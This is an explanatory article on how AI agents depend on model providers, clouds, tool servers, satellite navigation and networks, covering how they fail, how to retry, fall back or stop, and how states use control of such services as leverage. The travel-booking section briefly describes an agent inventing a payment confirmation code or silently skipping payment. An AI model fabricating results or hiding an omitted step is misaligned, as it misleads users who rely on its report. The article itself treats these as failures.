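# AI systems that depend on services controlled by states or third parties

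## What AI systems depend on and how those services fail

Many AI systems rely on services run by others. A coding assistant sends its requests to a model in a distant data center, a delivery drone uses satellite signals to find its position, and a driverless car may request guidance from a person in a control room when it reaches unfamiliar roadworks. Each of these services is a dependency, meaning something the AI system needs to do its task. The controlling party is the state, company or person able to change, deny or falsify the service. Dependencies create the engineering problem of what the system should do when a service fails, and a political problem because control of a service can give leverage over those who need it.

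### The agent loop

The engineering problem is most serious for agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any operation the surrounding software can perform for the model, such as searching the web, reading a file or charging a card.

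*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The program combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

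An AI system can depend on outside services at every stage. A model call usually travels over a network from the user's machine to a company that runs the model. A tool call may stay on the machine, such as when it lists the files in a folder, or go to a third party's server. The system then adds the result to the prompt, so one wrong result becomes part of the input to every later model call.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request, which either the customer's own software or Anthropic's servers carry out. Anthropic's servers run web search and code execution, so an agent that uses those tools gets its model and part of its toolkit from the same company, and one outage could disable both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single event disables several services that looked independent.

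### The services and who controls them

Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) broadcast signals from which a receiver computes its position and the time. States own the main systems. According to the US government's page *What is a Global Navigation Satellite System?*, the US Space Force operates GPS, whose civilian signal is free to everyone, while the European Union runs Galileo, Russia runs GLONASS and China runs BeiDou. Anyone with a suitable transmitter near the receiver can also interfere with the service, either by drowning out the signal (jamming) or by imitating it so that the receiver computes a false position or time (spoofing).

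The network link is the mobile, cable or satellite connection between an AI system and the remote services it uses. Telecom companies run it, and many governments can order them to shut it off. A machine that loses this link loses access to its cloud, model provider and remote helpers at the same time, though it can still receive satellite positioning signals.

Most remote services run on a cloud, meaning computing power and storage that customers rent. Control of the cloud is concentrated in three American companies. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports Synergy Research Group figures that give Amazon Web Services (AWS) 26% of worldwide enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. These figures measure shares of spending, not of AI agents, so they are only a rough guide to how many agents would stop if one of the companies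 did.

A model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, runs the model and answers requests for it. Google also sells cloud services, and Anthropic now has 2% of the cloud market in Synergy's figures, so the categories overlap. The provider decides which versions stay available, who may hold an account and what uses its rules permit, subject to its government's requirements. An organization with the necessary hardware can avoid this dependency by running a model with downloadable weights itself. Switching providers is harder in the middle of a task than between tasks. Bolin explains that when a Codex conversation grows too long, OpenAI's server condenses it and returns part of the condensed version in encrypted form. Another company's model presumably could not use that part.

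Some applications send their requests through a router, an intermediary that passes them to one or more model providers. Codex lets users set the address that receives its model requests, so they can point it at any service that accepts the same format. A router can save its customers money and switch to another provider when one goes down. But the application then depends on the router too, and the router's operator, which may be a large company or one person with a rented server, can read and alter the requests and answers passing through.

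Tool servers offer an agent functions to call, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic developed. *Exposed by Design* (2026) distinguishes servers that run as a program on the user's own machine from those that run as a web service on a commercial cloud platform, and cites a count of more than 21,000 publicly reachable MCP endpoints by May 2026. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) notes that both companies and private individuals publish tool servers, with very different standards of quality. Tool servers thus have the most varied controllers of any dependency, and users are least likely to know who those controllers are. Under the official MCP specification, developers should therefore treat a tool's description of its own behavior as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. A server can also change its list of tools during a conversation.

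Services with different owners can still depend on the same company's network. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to reach 179 remote tool servers. Of the 76 that accepted a connection, 65 had addresses on Cloudflare's network. A single hosting platform, Smithery, accounted for 56 of the 76, so Cloudflare's share across all tool servers may well be lower. Still, at least 9 of the 20 servers from outside Smithery must also have been on Cloudflare's network. The measurements date from June 2025, and the market has grown a great deal since.

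The last kind of service is remote human help. A driverless-car company employs or contracts people who advise a stuck vehicle, and a software agent may pause until its user, or a paid reviewer, approves a step. The business that operates the AI system, or its contractor, usually controls this service. One helper typically covers several machines, so help can run short when many of them need it at once.

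### How a service fails

A service is degraded when it works badly, for example, when a model provider that normally replies in two seconds takes a minute. It is withdrawn when whoever controls it deliberately denies access, as when a provider closes a customer's account. It is manipulated when it returns content that someone has deliberately falsified, such as an invoice on which a tool server has swapped the bank account number.

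Services often degrade through simple neglect. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,869 code repositories with remotely accessible tool servers and tested the servers weekly for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth, mainly because of faulty deployments after updates. They also traced the published versions of 515 servers and found that developers had modified or dropped 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version. Many public tool servers are probably hobby projects, and tools that businesses pay for may well last longer.

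These three conditions describe what has happened to the service. An agent in the middle of a task sees only what comes back, and what it can do depends largely on two other distinctions. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a test of tool-using agents around these distinctions in *When Tools Fail*. An explicit failure produces an error message or a timeout. A silent failure (they call it "implicit") is a well-formed answer that is wrong, stale or incomplete and carries no warning. A transient failure can be cleared by a retry, while a permanent failure lasts for the whole task.

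| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | A flight search returns error 503, "Service Temporarily Unavailable", and works a moment later | A map service returns error 451, "Unavailable For Legal Reasons", on every call |
| Silent | A fare tool returns yesterday's price once, then today's | A currency tool returns last month's exchange rate however often the agent asks |

Whether an outage counts as permanent or temporary depends on how long the agent has to finish its task. A two-hour outage is permanent for an agent that has ten minutes to book a flight, but temporary for one that has a week to write a market study. Error codes only partly help, because a service that returns a "temporarily unavailable" error may stay down all day.

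Silent failures are even harder to handle. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, a shop's inventory tool reports a negative number of items in stock because its updates arrive late. This is degradation, and the impossible number reveals it, but an attacker trying to mislead the agent would choose a believable number. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Function Calling* that, in general, an agent cannot directly determine whether a returned value is stale, whether an error is temporary, or whether two sources disagree because one of them is corrupt. It has to check indirectly, for example by calling again, consulting a second source or considering whether the answer makes sense.

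An acceptable response to a failed service may involve graceful degradation, which means losing some function in a planned and disclosed way instead of failing entirely or falsely reporting success. For example, a navigation app that loses its live traffic feed can keep giving directions, provided it notifies the driver that travel times no longer reflect the traffic. The system may also use a fallback, which is an alternative service or procedure for when the first choice fails. *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations*, a page of design guidance for AWS customers, suggests arranging fallbacks in a chain: the primary tool, a secondary tool, a reduced mode of operation and finally a handover to people.

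A safe stop means ending the activity in a state with acceptable risk. For automated vehicles, the technical term is "minimal risk condition", and the usual example is pulling over at the roadside. Stopping can itself be unsafe, as when a car stops in a tunnel or a program quits after taking money out of one account but before paying it into another.

### When the payment service stops answering

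Suppose a user asks a travel agent program to book a flight from Lisbon to Oslo, reserve a hotel and email the itinerary. The program finds a fare, the airline holds the seat until six in the evening, and the program calls the payment service. The call times out after thirty seconds. This failure is explicit but ambiguous, because the charge may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the confirmation was lost.

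The program could invent a result. Language models easily produce plausible text, and a confirmation code is just a short string of letters and digits. If the program makes one up, it then reserves a nonrefundable hotel room, and the traveler arrives at the airport without a ticket. The invented code hides an explicit failure from everyone who later relies on the result. Even the baseline instructions that Zhu and colleagues gave their test models forbid reporting a step as completed before calling the tool and receiving its result.

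Retrying indefinitely causes other problems. If the payment service is down for the evening, the hold on the seat expires while the program repeats the same call. If the service is overloaded, the extra calls add to the load. If the first charge did go through, each retry risks another charge. AWS warns against aggressively retrying a tool that has failed permanently and recommends an automatic cutoff. After five timeouts in a row, for example, the software might block calls to the tool for thirty seconds before testing it again.

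A program that silently skips a payment step can mislead the user even though it states nothing false. If it reserves the hotel and sends an itinerary that doesn't mention payment, the user, who asked for a booking, will read the itinerary as proof of one. Tian and colleagues list finishing before the required evidence is complete among the typical ways agents fail, along with retrying the wrong call and making up missing inputs.

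Like a competent human assistant, the program can first check whether the charge exists. It can also retry a few times under the same reference number so the payment service can detect duplicates. Once it has confirmed that the charge failed, it can try a second payment method if the user has authorized one. Otherwise it should stop before reserving the hotel and tell the user that payment is unconfirmed, that the seat is on hold until six, and that they should check their card statement before paying again. How many times to retry and when to switch depend partly on how often each service is available.

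### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show which response is best under stated assumptions about how often services fail and how much harm a mistake does, but not whether those assumptions hold in practice. In controlled experiments, researchers expose an agent to a known fault and record what it does. The 270 tools in the test by Zhu and colleagues are simulations with fixed outputs, so every model faces the same injected faults and the models can be compared fairly. The simulation also makes the test less realistic, since it leaves out malicious interference and failures that spread from one service to the next.

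Tests and measurements of deployed services, such as Sohail's survey of tool servers, examine real systems, but only the parts an outsider can reach and only on the dates of measurement. Case reports of outages and cut-offs give the most direct evidence about the events that matter most. They can establish that something happened and often how, but they are skewed toward failures big enough to make the news and rarely show what a better-prepared system would have done. Written rules record what authorities and companies tell operators to do, and surveys of operators record what they say they have prepared, but neither proves that the preparations work.

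## Theory: when to retry, switch, continue or stop

Engineers knew how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts long before anyone built AI agents. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines trust as "accepted dependence", and adds that the acceptance may be unthinking, or even unwilling if a system has no alternative. By this definition, an agent trusts a service to the extent that the agent's designers have made no provision for the service failing. The main provisions are retrying, switching to an alternative, continuing with old data and stopping. To choose among them, a designer needs to know how often services fail, both separately and together, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

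### How failures add up

Availability is the share of time that a service works. Suppose a travel-booking program needs a model provider, a fare search, a payment service, a hotel service and an email service, each available 99.5% of the time. If they fail independently and the program needs all five, it can work 0.995⁵ ≈ 97.5% of the time. The program is then down for about 217 hours (nine days) a year, compared with about 44 hours for each service.

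*The Calculus of Service Availability*, an article about how Google plans for this problem, suggests as a rule of thumb that each critical dependency should have one more nine of availability than the service that relies on it. A service that aims for 99.99% can be down for 53 minutes a year, and five dependencies at 99.999% would account for 26 of those minutes. People who build agents can rarely apply the rule, since they can't make a payment company more reliable. They can more easily follow the article's other advice, to make dependencies noncritical. If the travel program can finish a booking and email the itinerary later, it needs only four services at once, and its availability rises to 98.0%.

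Services with the same average failure rate can fail in very different patterns. If each call has an independent 0.5% chance of failing, a task that needs 100 successful calls has a 61% chance of completing without retries and a 99.8% chance if each call can be retried once. If the 0.5% comes from one long outage instead, nearly all tasks succeed on most days, but retries don't help during the outage.

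### Services that fail together

A second provider looks like a cheap solution to long outages. If two model providers are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time, or 53 minutes a year. Now suppose that 0.2 points of each provider's 1% have a common cause, such as a cloud company that both of them rent from. Both are then down for the shared 0.2%, plus the occasional overlap of the remaining 0.8%:

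0.2% + (0.8% × 0.8%) ≈ 0.21%

Both providers are down at the same time for 18 hours a year. When the first provider goes down, the chance that the backup is down too is 21%, instead of the 1% it would be if their failures were independent. A third provider with the same shared cause barely helps, because joint downtime can't fall below 0.2%.

Reliability engineers call this calculation the beta factor model, where beta is the fraction of failures that have a shared cause (here, 0.2). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes it in a handbook for assessing risks at reactors. The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group. The NRC's risk models use a more detailed method.

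The NRC handbook also lists reasons why components fail together, including similar design, environment, maintenance and operating practices. It notes that components from different manufacturers don't necessarily have different designs. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, the packing failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven pumps of one safety system, though the two types run on different sources of power. Separation does seem to help, since only about 10% of the 341 common-cause events in a preliminary review covering 1989 to 2021 involved similar components in different reactor units. Anyone choosing a backup model provider has much less data, mainly records of outages such as those of 3 September 2026.

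Switching can also cause an outage at one service to slow down another that was independent of it. Joe Magerramov, an Amazon engineer, gives an example in AWS's *Minimizing correlated failures in distributed systems*. When his home internet failed during the COVID-19 pandemic, he connected his laptop through his phone, which used a different company's network. Many of his neighbors did the same, and the mobile network slowed down. A backup model provider could slow down in the same way if thousands of agents switched to it within a minute.

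### Comparing the costs

Each option has an expected cost, which is the harm from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Consider an online shop whose agent is taking an order when the stock service times out. Assume the following:

- Turning the customer away costs €10 in lost profit on average.
- Asking a colleague in the stockroom costs €3 in staff time and always gives the right answer.
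- Selling something that isn't there costs €30. An hour-old stock count is wrong 4% of the time for toasters and 50% of the time for concert tickets.
- Retrying for thirty seconds costs €1, because some customers leave, and works 70% of the time. When it fails, the agent takes the cheapest remaining option.

The last column of the table is for a pharmacy at night, when its allergy records are unavailable and no colleague is on duty. The agent has an old copy of the records. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the copy lacks a relevant allergy, and the harm in that case is equivalent to €500,000.

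| | Toaster | Concert ticket | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry, then take the cheapest other option | €1.36 | €1.90 | €4 |
| Switch to asking a colleague | €3 | €3 | not possible |
| Continue on old data | €1.20 | €15 | €500 |
| Stop | €10 | €10 | €10 |

The agent should sell the toaster on the old count. For the ticket, it should retry and then ask a colleague, because ticket data go stale much faster. For the medicine, it should retry and then stop, because nobody can undo an allergic reaction. But stopping is also dangerous if the patient needs the drug tonight. If stopping does the equivalent of €1,000 of harm, dispensing on the old record becomes the less harmful choice once retries have failed, which is a good reason to have someone on duty.

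Some harms are hard to include in such a sum. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure catastrophic if its harm is orders of magnitude, "or even incommensurably", greater than the benefit of the service. Engineers sort failures by severity and set a maximum acceptable probability for each level. An agent might then have to rule out some options whatever their expected cost.

All the figures in the table are invented. Theory gives a rule for comparing the options but not the failure rates, and different rates can completely change which option is best. Measuring the rates is feasible for common failures but much harder for rare ones. If an agent's designers see no failures in 1,000 trials, they can be fairly confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. That limit is too high for the pharmacy, where a rate of 0.3% would make the expected harm €1,500 per order. Butler and Finelli argue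 in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing can't establish the failure rates required of software on which lives depend.

### Retrying without making things worse

A retry makes sense only for some errors. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts tool errors by the right next action. After a transient error, such as a dropped connection, the agent should repeat the call if that is safe. After a fixable error, such as an empty field, it should correct the call. If it lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. The remaining errors, such as a missing file, are ambiguous, and the right response depends on context.

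Even a sensible retry improves one client's chances by taking server time that other users may need. Marc Brooker, another Amazon engineer, calls retries "selfish" for this reason in AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*. If overload caused the failure, retries prolong the overload. The standard remedy is exponential backoff, in which the client doubles its wait after each failure, for example from one second to two, then four. Most designs cap the wait and limit the number of attempts. They also add jitter, a small random delay, so that clients that failed at the same moment don't all retry at once.

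Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry a failed request. In Brooker's example, a request passes through five layers with three tries at each, so a failing database at the bottom receives 3⁵ = 243 times its normal load. AWS therefore generally retries at only one layer. Agents are prone to the same problem. If the client library, the agent framework and the model each try a failing search three times, the result is 27 calls.

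A circuit breaker blocks calls to a failing tool for a while, then tests it again. A run of timeouts or a high error rate, such as half of all calls failing within a minute, can trigger it. In its guidance for agents, AWS calls circuit breakers the most effective control against cascading failures and recommends one for every external dependency. Brooker warns that they give a system a second mode of behavior that is hard to test and can slow its recovery. He prefers a retry budget, in which each retry uses up a token and a client with no tokens left can retry only at a slow, fixed rate. Either method probably works better when many agents share it, because a single agent may call a tool too few times to estimate the tool's error rate.

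Retrying a payment is riskier than retrying a search, because a charge that timed out may still have gone through. AWS often chooses an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and sets the timeout long enough for 99.9% of replies to arrive, so some calls time out just before they would have succeeded. If 30% of timed-out charges went through, retrying a €400 fare would charge the customer an extra €120 on average. Agents in experiments do repeat calls in this way.

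The reference number that lets a payment service detect duplicates is called an idempotency key. The client creates it before the first attempt and sends it with every attempt. The service stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of charging the card again. Brooker holds that operations with side effects aren't safe to retry without protection of this kind.

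The key can fail to prevent a double charge in two ways. A language model that writes a new request for each attempt may also make up a new key, so the surrounding software should create and store the key. The key also works only at the company that stored it. If the agent responds to the timeout by switching to another payment company, that company has no record of the first attempt and will charge the customer even if the first charge went through. After an ambiguous timeout, retrying at the same company with the same key is safer than switching.

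### Switching to something else

Amazon's engineers distinguish failover, which means using another copy of the same service, from fallback, which they define more narrowly than usual as using a different mechanism to get the same result. In AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, Jacob Gabrielson explains why Amazon almost never uses fallback. Around 2001, the company's website began to show shipping speeds, which each web server looked up in a local cache, a store of recent answers. If the cache failed, the server queried the main database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and every server queried the database at once. The database locked up, the whole website went down, and Amazon's warehouses worldwide stopped because they used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages with no shipping speeds.

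Gabrielson concludes that a fallback is rarely used, hard to test and likely to contain bugs that appear only in an emergency. Engineers at DoorDash, a food delivery company, accept that a fallback usually gives slower or poorer results but find that it works well as a last resort. AWS itself now recommends chains of fallbacks for agents. These positions are largely compatible, because Gabrielson objects mainly to fallbacks that nobody exercises. If a fallback is essential, he recommends running it constantly alongside the main path. For an agent, that could mean sending a small share of everyday requests to the backup model provider. Instructions tuned for one model may work poorly with another, and regular use could reveal such problems before an emergency.

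### When an answer looks wrong

Everything so far assumes that the agent knows something has failed. When a failure is silent, the agent can only suspect it, usually because of an automatic check, which can be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish false alarms, where the check reports a failure that hasn't happened, from unsignaled failures, where it misses a real one.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real. Suppose 2% of a tool's answers are corrupt, and a check flags 90% of those but also 5% of the good ones. Of 1,000 answers, 20 are corrupt and the check flags 18 of them, along with 49 of the 980 good answers. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are real. If each task needed 100 answers, an agent that stopped at every alarm would complete about one task in a thousand, and false alarms would cause nearly three-quarters of its stops.

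The alarm is still useful, because it raises the probability of corruption from 2% to 27%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 0.2%. The agent's next step should depend on the stakes. The shop loses €10 by stopping and €30 by acting on a bad answer, so it should stop only if the probability of a bad answer is above one-third, and 27% is below that threshold. The pharmacy shouldn't act on a flagged answer. Often the best response to an alarm is a second check. If that check is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, a second alarm raises the probability of corruption to 87%. Repeating the same check on the same answer provides almost no new information.

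This calculation works better for accidental errors than for attacks. An attacker who knows the check can write false answers that pass it, so the 90% may drop toward zero. The 2% isn't stable either, because someone who controls a tool can give correct answers for months and then falsify an important one.

### Asking several sources

An agent can also compare answers from separate sources. If two sources disagree, the agent knows that at least one is wrong, but not which. To outvote *f* dishonest sources that coordinate on the same false answer, the agent needs at least *f* + 1 honest sources, or 2*f* + 1 in total. That means three sources if one is dishonest and five if two are. If honest answers differ slightly, as exchange rates do, the agent can take the median, which always falls within the range of the honest answers as long as most sources are honest.

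Sources controlled by the same party should count as one. If one company hosts three of five sources, whoever takes over that company controls the vote. Honest sources can also be wrong together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this by having 27 students at two universities separately write the same program, which decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version was then run on a million tests. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But they failed on the same tests substantially more often than would be expected by chance, and on some tests eight of them failed together. Knight and Leveson suspected that people tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

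Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that some of them had misdescribed it. The experiment showed that voting has smaller benefits than the independence assumption implies, not that it is useless. The question has become practical again because, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes, language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program. Models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistakes more often than the students did.

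The problem is harder when several machines must agree, as when a group of drones must all follow the same landing order, because a liar can send different messages to different machines. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a commander sending orders to lieutenants, where the commander or any of the lieutenants may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one the commander sent.

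Three generals can't manage this if one is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", and Lieutenant 2 reports having received "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent conflicting orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, if Lieutenant 2 did receive "retreat", they have to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

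Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes the order they received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant lies, the two true versions are the majority. If the commander lies, the lieutenants all have the same three versions, so they still make the same choice. Tolerating *f* traitors requires at least 3*f* + 1 generals. Unforgeable signatures remove this requirement, because two conflicting orders signed by the commander show that the commander is the traitor.

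A single agent that compares exchange rates doesn't face this problem and needs only 2*f* + 1 sources. Machines can also agree on something false. Lamport and colleagues point out that their method ensures only that every machine uses the same input, so an important input still needs several independent sensors. A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but the sender may still be lying.

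### Stopping or continuing by default

Designers can't foresee every case, so an agent needs a default for when it can't tell what is wrong. Lamport and colleagues chose "retreat" as the default for lieutenants who receive no order, though their proof would work equally well with "attack".

An agent has good reason to stop after an unexplained failure, because it is in a situation its designers didn't plan for and its next step may rest on false information. A wrong payment or a deleted database can do almost unlimited damage, while a halted task usually causes a modest delay, during which a person can investigate. Swedish State Railways built this default into signals around Gothenburg. According to Knight and Leveson, two programs controlled the signals, and if their results differed, the lights turned red. This reasoning holds only if halting is safe, halts are rare, someone will notice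 them and nobody gains by causing one. If an agent halts whenever a service stops responding, whoever controls the service can stop the agent at will.

One reason to continue is that many systems have nowhere safe to stop. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control the flaps and slats on its wings. If they disagreed, the system disconnected itself and the crew flew on using backup procedures. A robotaxi that loses outside help can stop, but it may end up in the middle of traffic. One outage can also stop every agent that uses the service at once, which may leave too few people to deal with them.

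Continuing is safest when designers have prepared for it. Amazon's cloud sends its servers their access credentials in advance, and the credentials stay valid for many hours, so the servers keep working if the system that distributes credentials fails. Presumably, a stolen credential can also stay useful for longer. More generally, continuing by default assumes that old data remain accurate for long enough, that people can undo the agent's mistakes, and that the agent discloses that it is working with reduced information.

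Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-stop if all its failures are halts, and fail-safe if all its failures are minor. Stopping by default makes an agent fail-stop, but it is fail-safe only if halting does little harm. That harm varies from one step to the next, so it makes more sense to set a default for each action than for the whole agent. A travel program that has stopped booking because the payment service is down can still compare hotels, since searching commits nobody to anything. A drone that loses its network link in midair needs a way to land without it. If its designers can't provide one, they have probably made the drone too dependent on the link.

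## Theory: how control of a service becomes leverage

If a drone can't land without its network link, whoever operates the link has power over the drone's owner. The operator can ask for something in return for keeping the link on, and if the owner agrees, the operator never has to switch it off. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of leverage in trade and finance since the 1940s, and people who write about AI have borrowed most of their theory from that work.

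### Unequal dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Two countries that trade can each hurt the other by stopping, but seldom equally. Suppose a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbor, and those goods make up 1% of the neighbor's imports. If the trade stops, the small country has a crisis, while the neighbor has to find another supplier. Hirschman called the resulting power the "influence effect". As the economist Barry Eichengreen explains, a dominant state can arrange its trade so that disruptions mostly hurt its partners.

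Economists have recently begun to measure this leverage. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes work by David Yang and Ernest Liu, who estimated how much power each country gets from being able to disrupt trade. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. But their measure covers trade between countries, so it misses much of American leverage, which comes from other sources.

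### Hubs

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces that leverage to the shape of networks. A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. New members tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, because they can reach everyone else through them, and operators save money by routing traffic through a few central points. A few nodes therefore become hubs, which get harder to leave as they grow.

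Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by a New York competitor. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and had become a much larger dependency than the one its founders had wanted to avoid.

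A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or deny others access to it. Farrell and Newman call the first the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else, and the second the chokepoint effect. To watch traffic, the state needs physical or legal access to the hub, agencies with the power to collect the data, and traffic that users can't easily reroute. To deny access, it needs the legal power to make the hub refuse service, and there must be so few hubs that the target can't go around them. If the hubs are in several countries, those countries have to cooperate.

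A state therefore needs both a hub on its territory and institutions that can use it for leverage. SWIFT is in Belgium, but the European Union's financial regulation was so fragmented that it could use SWIFT against someone only if its members agreed unanimously. So much internet traffic crossed American networks that Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, called surveillance "a home game for us". But no American institution could make internet companies cut off other countries. Where trade has no hub, as in the oil market, neither monitoring nor denying access gives anyone much power.

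### The hubs of AI

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, apply the argument to the most capable AI models. They cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run such models. All fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries. Almost everyone else reaches them through a company's online interface or a cloud platform. An order to the company that makes a model can stop access on every platform at once, as an American export-control order did in June 2026. Export law has thus given the United States the power to deny access to AI models, a power it lacked over the internet in 2019.

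Woodward and Rogoyski point out that after a cut-off, a government can restore access to some users before others and ask for something in return. The conditions might include buying from certain suppliers or limiting cooperation with China. The United Arab Emirates accepted terms of this kind in its AI partnership with the United States.

The panopticon effect may be stronger for AI agents than for most internet services. Since every model call includes the earlier tool results, the provider receives a running record of the task, including any files and messages the agent has read. Whether a government can see that record depends on how long the provider keeps it and what the law allows.

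### What a threat is worth

A simple model shows how much leverage a dependency creates. The dependent party's loss from a cut-off is:

loss = (value lost per day × days needed to replace the service) + switching costs

Suppose a port uses an AI agent to schedule its cranes and trucks, and the agent relies on a foreign model provider. The figures here are invented. Without the model, the port loses €200,000 a day. Switching to another provider would take 60 days and require €3 million for new software and retraining, so a cut-off would cost the port €15 million in total.

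The provider's government now threatens to cut off the port unless it cancels a contract with a company from a rival state. Canceling would cost the port €6 million, less than the €15 million it would lose in a cutoff, so it should give in if it believes the threat. The government values the cancellation at €10 million, and cutting off the port would cost the government €2 million in lost taxes and diplomatic trouble. The threat is credible because carrying it out would cost the government less than it would gain if the port then complied.

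Now suppose the port has a fallback on its own computers that can take over immediately and preserves 90% of the value.

| | No fallback | Fallback ready |
|---|---|---|
| Value lost over 60 days | €12 million | €1.2 million |
| Switching costs | €3 million | €3 million |
| Total loss from a cut-off | €15 million | €4.2 million |
| Cost of giving in | €6 million | €6 million |
| Port's cheaper choice | Give in | Refuse |

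The fallback also makes the threat less credible. If the government expects the port to refuse even after a cut-off, it would lose €2 million by carrying out the threat and gain nothing, unless it wanted to frighten other ports.

The port's fallback makes refusing cheaper than giving in only if it preserves more than 75% of the value. A port that has never tested its fallback won't know whether it meets that threshold, and may give in when it didn't need to. If the fallback costs €1 million a year to maintain, it pays for itself as insurance when the yearly chance of a cut-off is above about 9%. It may be worth having even when the chance is lower, because it reduces what others can demand.

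Leverage is also greatest before a cut-off begins and declines as it continues. If the port has no fallback but refuses anyway, after 45 days it faces only 15 more days of losses and the €3 million of switching costs, a total of €6 million. From then on, giving in no longer saves it money.

The model assumes that both sides know these figures, which they rarely do. It also leaves out surveillance, which needs no threat and which the port may never discover. An emergency fallback doesn't protect against surveillance, because the port's data still go through the foreign provider the rest of the time.

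### States, providers and large customers

A state can often threaten a cut-off at less cost than a company can, because the company would lose most of the revenue. American AI companies earn a growing share of their income from foreign customers, which gives them a reason to resist controls. Woodward and Rogoyski count this as a real restraint but note that the June 2026 order overrode it. Threats cost even less when a government can choose its targets. Cutting off the port would cost far more than €2 million if the government had to shut down the model for everyone to do it.

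A provider usually wants money or better terms from its customers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how the largest companies can be a customer's supplier, investor and competitor at the same time, and how switching costs lock customers in. But a provider that raises its price has less leverage than a government that orders a sudden cut-off. If the price rises, the port can keep using the old service while it prepares the new one, so leaving costs it only the €3 million. A contract that guarantees 60 days' notice would likewise remove €12 million of the €15 million loss. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend such clauses where customers can get them, but a contract with a company can't stop the company's government from ordering an immediate withdrawal.

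A large customer can have leverage over a provider. A provider might earn €500 million a year, €100 million of it from one bank, and have to pay for the chips serving the bank even if the bank leaves. If the bank already has a second provider and could move for €5 million, it can demand a lower price, longer notice or a copy of the model to run itself if the service ends. Hirschman's inequality then favors the customer. Few customers are this important to a provider, so Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that smaller states negotiate in coalitions.

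### Does leverage wear out?

The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye belonged to an older school of thought that expected interdependence to restrain everyone. They held that global networks have several possible hubs, that dependence usually runs both ways, and that inequalities tend to shrink as new connections form. Farrell and Newman wrote partly in answer to them, and the growth of SWIFT is good evidence against the last point. AI models may fit Keohane and Nye's view better. A bank has to use the same messaging system as other banks, whereas a company can use a different model from the one its suppliers and customers use. Models come from a few companies mainly because they are expensive to develop, so a customer who finds a good alternative can switch without persuading anyone else to.

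Using a service as leverage also gives those who depend on it a reason to leave, as Farrell and Newman expected in 2019. After the United States excluded the Chinese company ZTE from its supply chains, China's government reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips, and Western threats to cut Russia off from SWIFT increased Russian interest in other payment systems. Farrell and Newman thought American power would be most at risk if allies began to leave, since European states control important hubs themselves or could build credible alternatives. Sometimes the possibility of being denied a service is reason enough to leave, and Woodward and Rogoyski give satellite navigation as an example.

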